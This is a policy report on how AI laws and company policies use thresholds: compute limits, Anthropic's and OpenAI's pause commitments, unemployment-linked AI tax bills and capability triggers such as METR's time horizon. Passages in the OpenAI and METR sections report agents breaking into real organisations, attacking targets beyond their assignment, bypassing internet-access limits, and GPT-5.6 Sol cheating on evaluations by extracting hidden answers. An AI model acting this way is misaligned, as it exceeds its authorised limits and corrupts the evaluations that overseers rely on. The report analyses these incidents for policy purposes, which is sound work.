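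A model's performance also depends on how much computation it uses to answer a question. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps, and a user can have a model try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the European and American thresholds it reviewed count this computation. It argues that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that spends more computation on each answer. A hundredfold saving probably won't be possible on every task, since repeated attempts help most where it is easy to check which answer is right. Epoch AI would not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores, because the models' extra computation at run time meant that scores no longer had the usual relation to training compute.

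Under the European code of practice, developers consider computation at run time when they assess risks. This helps only with models above the training threshold, because developers of models below it don't have to make these assessments.

Better training methods weaken a fixed compute threshold over time. If developers needed a third as much compute each year for the same result, a capability that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 7 × 10^23 in 2026. The newer model would be far below the European threshold but as dangerous as the 2023 model that exceeded it. Developers have also been spending more on their largest models, so the threshold covers a growing number of models that are well behind the most advanced ones. Raising it would exempt those models but also leave a wider range of increasingly capable models below it, so no single number can correct both problems.

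### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. They came from 12 developers. The European code's drafters had assumed that 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, so 12 was already near the top of that range, although some of the 12 may not offer their models in Europe.

Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 with fair confidence. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and the true figure could be below the American threshold. Developers rarely publish their models' training compute, so there is no official count of the models above either threshold.

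More recent totals are forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its range for 2027 is 10 to 80, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many compete to build the most advanced models. For the European threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

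No developer appears to have publicly contested its classification or admitted keeping a training run below a threshold. The Commission keeps what companies tell it confidential, so a dispute could be under way without the public knowing. Meta refused to sign the European code, as PPC Land reported, but the code is voluntary and refusing did not exempt Meta's models from the law. The clearest resistance came from governments. Epoch AI estimates that two models from the French developer Mistral took 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so France's proposal for a higher threshold could have exempted Mistral from the duties.

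### Laws that make companies write their own thresholds

California's law requires capability thresholds but lets the developer choose them. A developer with enough revenue must describe how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it will do then. The state defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Signatories to the European code similarly set their own tiers of systemic risk, describe the safeguards for each, and estimate when a model will reach the next one.

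These documents contain if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability. California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so breaking such a promise violates the law. But a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the European code, a developer that changes its framework records what it changed and why.

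AI developers set the thresholds in their own commitments, run the tests, and decide whether the original promise still makes sense. A bank can misreport its capital, but it cannot lower the 8% threshold it has to meet.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. As models became more capable, Anthropic would have to meet stricter requirements for security and protection against misuse. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause training more powerful models.

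In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model could give substantial help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, though Anthropic had not established that it could. Applying the level without waiting for proof reduced the chance of missing a real danger. The safeguards were ready, so the pledge did not require a pause.

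Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) describes it as a complete rewrite, built on roadmaps for future safety work and regular reports on risk. It dropped the old pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would not pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

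Under the old policy, a pause depended on Anthropic's model and safeguards. It now also depends on how close Anthropic's rivals are. The policy no longer commits Anthropic to pause in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to go ahead without safeguards.

Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone could make things worse. If a careful developer pauses and others do not, those with weaker protections set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that a halt by the company would not help anyone. He may be right, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The argument also supports a law that binds every developer more than it supports having no commitment at all.

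Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME that he understood the change but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

Pauses still happen. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company was responding to an incident, and it chose the length and scope of the pause at the time rather than in advance.

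In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for an antitrust exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objected that Amodei did not mention that Europe had written much of this into law in August 2025.

### OpenAI's Critical level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, a Critical model is one that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not yet worked out what protection such a model would need, so the framework required it to halt further development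 until it had.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The first dispute was over the lower threshold. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards required by the company's own framework, and so of breaking California's new law. OpenAI replied after the release that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

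In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

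On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI's commitment had some effect, since the company restricted a valuable product and interrupted work on it before it was certain that the model was Critical. But OpenAI did not stop all development, and it restarted the large training run four days before announcing that Astra had reached the threshold. The company may have needed those four days to finish testing. Still, a company that decides when its own model has crossed a threshold can delay that decision until it is ready for the consequences, as an official can delay certifying a condition in a statute.

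Outside testing gave some reason for concern about the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The released version has the filters, so the result does not show how often it would do the same.

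The broadest pause came after the release. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By September 25 OpenAI had announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also dropped its plan to release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

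The Critical threshold measured what Astra could do in a cyberattack, not the actions by an agent that led to the September pause. California's law might also have missed the July break-in. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and it counts deception of the developer only in some circumstances, excluding tests designed to provoke it.

OpenAI has paused training of its latest models and promised to resume only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). The condition for resuming has no number or date, and OpenAI will decide when it is met.

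## Bills and proposals that tie AI taxes or benefits to unemployment

In 2026 several American politicians and AI developers proposed using unemployment or other signs of job loss to decide when AI companies should pay more tax or workers should get more help. AI developers decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a capability threshold, but they can't change the US unemployment rate by rewriting a policy, because a federal agency, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), produces it. Two of the proposals are bills with thresholds that would bind the government if Congress passed them. The others only suggest what a law might contain.

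### A tax on AI that rises with unemployment

Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, H.R. 10044, on August 6 (U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs.

PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, summarizes the formula in *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Each year, a company that develops, modifies or sells access to a large AI model would owe the larger of two amounts. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process. The second is 3% of what customers pay for its AI services, plus 3% of certain dealings with related companies.

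Those rates would apply when U-4, a measure of unemployment, is 5.0% or lower, and both would rise when it is higher. U-4 counts everyone in the official unemployment rate plus discouraged workers, who want a job and looked for one in the past year but stopped because they think there is none for them. The rates would come back down as U-4 fell, but companies would pay the basic tax however low unemployment was.

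The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration. States, cities, tribes, colleges and non-profits would compete for its grants and use them to hire people in 17 fields, including childcare, housing and infrastructure. Each job would have to be full-time and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid leave.

The tax would start a year after the bill became law, and the new agency would have to choose among applicants before anyone was hired. Giving an unemployed worker an extra week of benefits takes much less time than planning a city housing project.

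The bill would also let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. A sudden jump in unemployment might count as one, so an administration that disliked the tax could try to suspend it just as the rates went up.

### How the bill deals with redefined tokens

H.R. 10044 taxes the value of tokens instead of their number. A token is whatever fragment of text a developer's software treats as one unit, so a developer could halve a fixed tax per token by changing its software to split a page of text into 500 tokens instead of 1,000. That change would not reduce the tax under H.R. 10044, because the page would still be worth the same.

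A company could also claim that its customers were paying for software or support and that the tokens were worth very little. The second calculation covers this because it uses what customers pay for the whole AI service. If they pay $10 billion and the company values its tokens at $4 billion, the token calculation gives $80 million, the payment calculation gives $300 million, and the company owes the larger amount.

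The token calculation matters most when a company gives its service away. Suppose a company earns $1 billion from subscriptions, but its free users consume tokens that would sell for $9 billion and its subscribers consume another $1 billion worth. It would owe 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, instead of $30 million. The tax also covers deals with related companies, which makes it harder to avoid by selling cheaply to an affiliate.

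Both calculations still need a price. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and charges one fee for both, someone has to decide how much of the fee is for AI. Tokens from a model that a company uses only internally have no market price.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different rule because the developer may never sell access to them. Under the bill described in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the company running such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that cut its support staff after installing an open-weight model could say it did so because sales were down. The tax authority would then have to establish the reason for the layoffs, which the rest of the bill does not require.

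### Senator Wyden's extra weeks

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in late October, would extend unemployment benefits "for 52 weeks" if unemployment reached 8.5%, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The usual maximum is 26 weeks. World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, a Chinese-language article based on New York Times reporting, describes an additional 26 weeks in which workers could learn new skills.

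The two accounts agree if 52 weeks is the total, but the 52 weeks seem more likely to come on top of the regular benefit. Wyden's 2025 bill, S. 2312, adds 52 weeks to the regular benefit at the same 8.5% step. CBS News quotes the new bill as applying in "high unemployment periods", a phrase that also appears in a section heading of the U.S. Senate text of S. 2312. On this reading, a worker with 26 regular weeks could draw 78 weeks in all at 8.5% unemployment, and the 26 weeks of training support would be a separate benefit.

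Other Democrats would tax AI without waiting for unemployment to reach a threshold. Senator Mark Kelly's September bill would impose a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI use and a 50% tax on excess profits. The money would go into a fund that could pay to retrain displaced workers. CBS News mentions no unemployment test in its coverage of the bill.

### Proposals that are not yet draft laws

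In June, Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States that recommends using the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger", because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. It describes three tiers, with unemployment at about 5%, at about 10% and above historical peaks.

The first tier lists measures to take now, including wage insurance, training grants and an investment account for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic argues that the accounts must start before any disruption is visible because they need time to grow. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in 20 years but only about $1,280 in five. A trigger would be a poor way to start the accounts because it would open them just when people needed to spend the money.

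If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support expanding unemployment insurance and retraining, and paying for the basic needs of people who had exhausted their benefits or could not find a first job. It would also support regulation to slow firms' displacement of workers, provided that the rules applied to every firm. The framework suggests that Congress consider making the extension of unemployment benefits automatic and uniform across states, but does not propose that the other measures start automatically.

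For the third tier, the framework lists possible measures such as a universal basic income, higher capital gains taxes and taxes on AI use, but does not yet recommend any of them. The threshold is also unclear. The monthly unemployment rate peaked at 14.8% in April 2020 and fell quickly, while economists put the rate in 1933 at about 25%. The difference between those rates is more than 17 million people in today's workforce. Anthropic would have to pay some of the listed taxes, so it has an interest in leaving them for later, although it writes that it is willing to pay its fair share.

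OpenAI made a similar suggestion in a policy paper in April. Unemployment benefits and other aid would expand when measures of displacement passed preset thresholds, and shrink as conditions improved.

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, proposed an "AI Dividend" the same month while running for Congress. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, he would have taxed AI use and equity in the leading AI companies, and paid the money directly to people to compensate them for displacement. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

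### What the latest figures would trigger

In November 2026 the unemployment rate was 4.0% and 6.9 million people were unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes BLS data. Those numbers imply a labour force of about 172 million. The table applies these figures to the three proposals that state thresholds.

| Proposal | Indicator and threshold | Response | What would end it | Result in November 2026 |
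|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | U-4 above 5.0% | Higher tax on AI use, to fund jobs | Rates fall with U-4, but the basic tax stays | Basic rates of 2% and 3% |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployment of 8.5% for the longest benefits | Probably 52 extra weeks | The end of the high unemployment period | No 52-week extension |
| Anthropic, second tier | Unemployment of about 10% | More income support and retraining | Recovery of the labour market, with no figure given | Not reached |
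| Anthropic, third tier | Unemployment above historical peaks | Undecided | Undecided | Not reached |

U-4 would have passed 5.0% in November only if there had been about 1.8 million discouraged workers, compared with several hundred thousand in recent years. An unemployment rate of 8.5% would mean 7.8 million more unemployed people than now, and 10% would mean 10.3 million more. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. National figures do not yet show a rise toward that range. The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026) reports that the rate stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October.

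The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In testimony to a Senate committee, the economist Palagashvili cited two studies that found weaker entry into such jobs at the same ages, but neither found a broad rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers.

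A gap of this size could hardly change the national unemployment rate. If 2 million people in this age group would normally work in the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall is 380,000 people. Even if all of them were unemployed, the national rate would be only about 0.2 percentage points higher. Many would instead take a different job or go back to college, and so would not count as unemployed.

November's figures show the same problem on a small scale. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell from the 4.1% reported for October in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The employed share of the population stayed at 59.3%, but the share working or looking for work fell from 61.9% to 61.8%. A change that small could be sampling error. But if AI mainly made people give up looking for work, a trigger based on the official unemployment rate could fail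 to activate for years.

### Whether a trigger should require proof that AI caused the job loss

None of these thresholds depends on why people are unemployed. If a banking crisis raised U-4 to 8%, AI companies would pay the higher tax under H.R. 10044 even if no one had lost a job to AI. Requiring proof that AI caused the unemployment would prevent this, but Congress has tried that approach with imports, and it worked badly at first.

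Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, offered longer benefits and retraining to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Workers had to show both that tariff concessions were the main cause of a rise in imports and that those imports were the main cause of their layoffs. The government did not approve any group of workers until 1969. In 1974 Congress dropped the test about tariffs and required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Many more workers then qualified, but an investigator still had to examine each case. The programme stopped approving new groups in July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

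Proving that AI caused a layoff would usually be harder. Customs officials record imports, but nobody records when software takes over part of a job. The employer may not even use AI. For example, a translation agency might lay off staff because its clients have started using a chatbot, or because a rival uses AI to charge half as much. Palagashvili points out that task automation is not the same as job loss, and an employer that replaces some of a worker's tasks may still keep the worker.

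Several bills are meant to produce better data on how AI affects work. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner want to make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Warner also sponsors a bill for a voluntary scheme, according to FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts*. Companies would share anonymised data on how AI is changing work, and officials could not treat a company worse for declining. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support that bill. In July, Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper urged support for a third approach, adding questions about AI to federal surveys, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

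*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026 and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Reliability also depends on how the government uses companies' reports. A company may now prefer to blame AI for a layoff rather than weak sales, because AI sounds more modern. If the same report raised its taxes, it would have a reason to blame something else. Workers' survey answers would be harder for a company to manipulate, but many workers do not know why they were laid off.

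A legislature could start aid to workers when unemployment rises for any reason, because people who lose their jobs need the same help whether the cause is AI or a recession. It could use evidence about AI to decide who pays, which is a less urgent question. H.R. 10044 uses the U-4 unemployment measure for both decisions, which is simpler but makes the AI industry pay more in every recession.

### Whether unemployment insurance is enough

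The case for Wyden's approach is that the programme already has staff and payment systems in every state. But *AI Is Changing Work*, a Common Dreams opinion article that calls for wider coverage, reports that the programme still misses about three-quarters of unemployed people and that fewer than 13% receive benefits in some states. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that claims in 2026 did not rise when unemployment did. That increase must have been brief or local, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026) gives the same national rate, 4.3%, for May 2025 and May 2026, but the objection about low coverage does not depend on that trend.

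Extending unemployment benefits doesn't help people who never qualified for them. Eligibility depends on past wages, so a graduate who has never had a job gets no regular benefit to extend. This is a serious gap if AI's first effect is to reduce entry-level hiring. Anthropic's payments for basic needs would cover such people after a period of documented job search.

The systems that deliver benefits are also weak. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) reports that new unemployment claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million at the start of the pandemic, almost ten times the previous record. By then it was too late for major reforms. Anthropic notes that some states took months to carry out the emergency extensions because their computer systems were old. In a future crisis, people could still wait months for benefits even if a trigger took effect on time.

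### Whether aid slows adjustment

Phil Gramm, co-author of the 1985 deficit law, and Mike Solon are among those who argue that aid slows workers' adjustment to economic change. A worker who spends a year waiting for a job that is gone for good loses a year she could have spent starting again elsewhere.

Anthropic's framework says that extended benefits did little to discourage job search in the Great Recession and the pandemic. But benefits already lasted a very long time in those years, and Acosta and colleagues found that extra weeks raise unemployment more when the existing benefit period is short.

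Other kinds of aid reward people for taking new jobs. If a worker who earned $60,000 can find only a job that pays $40,000, wage insurance that covers half the difference would give her $10,000 a year, but only if she takes the job. Anthropic cites American research suggesting that wage insurance pays for itself, because recipients draw less in benefits and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

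Results for retraining are also mixed, but evidence from Trade Adjustment Assistance offers some support for it. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared similar workers whose cases had gone to stricter or more lenient investigators. Those who were approved earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. His method relied on investigators disagreeing about similar cases, and that disagreement is evidence that the cause of a layoff is hard to prove.

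### When the jobs do not come back

Most unemployment programmes end when unemployment falls, on the assumption that people have found work. After a permanent loss of jobs, unemployment can also fall because people have stopped looking for work. Suppose 10 million people in a labour force of 100 million are unemployed, and 4 million of them stop looking. The official rate drops from 10% to 6.25%, although the number of people with jobs has not changed.

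U-4 works better at first because it still includes discouraged workers, so it stays at 10%. But BLS counts people as discouraged only if they have looked for work in the past year. After 12 months without searching, the 4 million drop out of U-4 too, and the AI tax under H.R. 10044 falls. A second test based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who are employed would still reflect that they are out of work.

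A programme without a lookback can fail in the opposite way, because it never ends if people keep looking for work and unemployment stays at 9%. Congress would then have created a permanent income for the long-term unemployed without voting for one. Anthropic argues that benefits should move towards the same amount for everyone as extensions grow longer, since it is hard to justify paying people for years in proportion to their old salaries. It also expects to phase out some of its earlier measures if most people can no longer rely on work for income. The framework does not specify an indicator that would show whether a rise in unemployment was temporary or permanent, and the figures could look the same in either case for the first year or two.

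Another problem with H.R. 10044 is that the jobs it creates would lower U-4, the indicator that sets its tax rates. Suppose U-4 is 6% in a labour force of 100 million, and the higher tax pays for a million new jobs. If unemployed people fill them all, U-4 drops to 5% and the tax returns to its basic rates. The bill favours permanent jobs, but the extra revenue that paid for them would stop. Saving some of each year's revenue in a reserve would help, as would lowering the rates slowly.

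### Paying for the response

Anthropic's framework recommends borrowing to pay for income support after a sudden rise in unemployment, as governments normally do in a recession. Borrowing works less well if the jobs never return, because the payments continue year after year. The United States also taxes work more heavily than capital, so if AI shifted income from wages to profits, the government would collect a smaller share of national income in tax while having to support more people.

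A tax on AI would raise more as the industry grew, but at its basic rates it would pay for few jobs compared with the number lost in mass unemployment. If customers spent $200 billion a year on AI services, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion. At $75,000 a job, including benefits and administration, that would pay for 80,000 jobs. Paying for a million jobs would require a 37.5% tax, and more than ten million people would have lost their jobs in the example of 10% unemployment above.

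Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues that if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs, the tax will raise little revenue. That is true only if AI also sells poorly. Companies might buy a lot of AI to help their existing staff do more, and they would then pay the tax even though nobody had lost a job.

An AI tax is least reliable if unemployment rises because the AI industry has crashed. If spending on AI services halved from $200 billion to $100 billion, the tax rate would have to double to raise the same $6 billion. The bill limits the programme's spending to what the tax raises, whereas the government can borrow to pay unemployment benefits.

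### The position after the November elections

Neither bill has passed either chamber. H.R. 10044 has gone to two House committees and gained one more sponsor, Representative Ro Khanna. World Journal reports that even the Hawley-Warner bill on layoff data has stalled despite support from both parties, because most Republicans follow President Trump's hands-off approach to AI.

All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors will then have more allies, because Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance, so he would normally become its chairman. Because much of what he and Casar want concerns taxes and benefits, Democrats could try to pass it through reconciliation,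 which does not require 60 votes in the Senate. They would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

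## Proposals to tie AI regulation to measured capability

Unemployment is a late indicator of AI progress, because a developer has to build an AI system and an employer has to adopt it before anyone loses a job to it. Some lawyers and researchers therefore propose triggers based on what AI systems can do. Most of these proposals would bring rules into force as AI becomes more dangerous, but one would delay a rule until AI has made it cheap to follow.

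### Skladany's branches and sliding scales

Skladany proposes that legislators use different devices for different kinds of uncertainty. For example, nobody knows whether AI will help or harm children's education, so a law could contain a decision tree with a separate set of rules for each outcome. The law would restrict children's access to AI if researchers found that it harmed learning, and increase government spending on AI in schools if they found that it helped.

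He thinks models will probably keep getting more capable, so he prefers triggers and sliding scales for rules about the models themselves. As chatbots improved, a law could require more of them to record the reasoning behind their answers. Fewer people would have access to medical research models, and AI engineers would face stricter background checks. Past some level of capability, the law would bar developers from connecting models that design biological agents to robots that make them.

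Skladany calls AI developers' if-then commitments promising but insufficient. They do not cover every developer, they carry no penalties, and each company decides privately which safeguards are enough.

He does not choose the benchmarks or the numbers. A single threshold works if the test is accurate near one score, but a sliding scale needs a test that is accurate at every level. Tests that separate weak models often cannot separate strong ones, because the strong models all score close to 100%. Under the education law, somebody would have to decide what the research had found, which is difficult because studies often disagree.

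### A rule that waits until compliance is cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it for less than a set cost. The paper predicts that future AI systems will be able to test models, write the required reports and watch for security incidents cheaply. Its two authors place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, and they intend the trigger to appeal to both.

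Their example is a law that would fine anyone who exported certain models without authorization. It would cover a model if training used more than $10 million of computing and if the model substantially helped a person without advanced training in synthetic biology to make a pathogen. "Substantially" means raising the person's chance of success by 50% or cutting the cost by 50%, compared with having only the internet. Human experts now do much of the work of checking this, which a small company might not be able to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed that

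- could tell whether the law covered a model, with no more than 1% false positives and 1% false negatives;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could easily review.

The figures are placeholders, but they show how demanding such a condition can be. Suppose companies test 1,000 models, of which five are dangerous. With a false positive rate of 1%, the test flags about ten harmless models along with the five dangerous ones. The limit on false negatives would be harder to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an evaluator would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and miss none. Evaluators would probably struggle to find that many, and building them for the test would itself be dangerous. The Secretary might never be able to make the finding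 needed for the law to take effect.

The paper acknowledges that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap, and that the rule would then start too late. It also accepts that AI cannot automate every duty. An AI agent cannot, for example, physically guard a data centre or shorten a six-month waiting period.

An automatability trigger limits the cost of compliance for every company, whereas a compute threshold only ensures that the companies paying for it are rich. The trigger also gives software firms reason to expect a market for compliance tools, although an AI developer that disliked the rule would have a reason not to build them. A legislature could reduce the risk that the rule starts too late by adding a second condition, so that the rule took effect when compliance became cheap or when a model reached a stated level of danger, whichever came first.

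### Two thresholds for automated AI research

In March 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not make clear what would count as meaningful approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, tried to make the idea more concrete after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The contributors, from American, Chinese and other institutions, agreed on two thresholds.

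| Threshold | Definition | What developers should do by then |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents automate most research and engineering inside a company | Giving up the agents would cost the company more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers | Understand how the company trains its systems, tests them and establishes that they are safe; detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power |
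| AI agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities | Agents could reach such capabilities quickly (within a year, for example), with a handful of people helping and less than 100 times the computing power used to train leading models | Quickly tell the home government about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research; prevent outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software |

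"Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross this second threshold, because software improvements alone may not produce such rapid progress.

Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". A legislature that wanted to use them as triggers would need an earlier warning, because the safeguards have to be ready when a threshold is reached and most take more than two years to prepare. For research automation, Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code agents write, how long a task they can complete, and how useful technical staff find them. They propose no metric for catastrophic capabilities, because the evidence is hard to specify in advance.

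In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) lists six capabilities that should trigger burdensome safeguards, including the ability to automate AI research. He proposes testing for each with a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could run in practice. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help make a real weapon, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

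### The time horizon as an indicator

METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate for an indicator. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

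Suppose a law took effect when any model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, a normal working week. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so METR could not rule out that the model was already past the threshold. The test had too few long tasks to give a precise estimate. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

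A worse problem was that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR (2026) had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator excludes those four attempts.

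METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. The higher figure would have triggered the 40-hour law, but the lower one would not have. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

Legislators would have to choose how to score cheating on capability tests, and neither extreme is satisfactory. Counting it as success credits a model with work it did not do, but if it counts as failure, a model that is good at breaking into the systems around it gets a low score. That ability may be one of the dangers the law is meant to address.

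There is also a dispute about whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real ones, partly because a computer must be able to score them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports results for real research tasks at the company. In October its agents succeeded on 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of around three hours, compared with METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a rival model.

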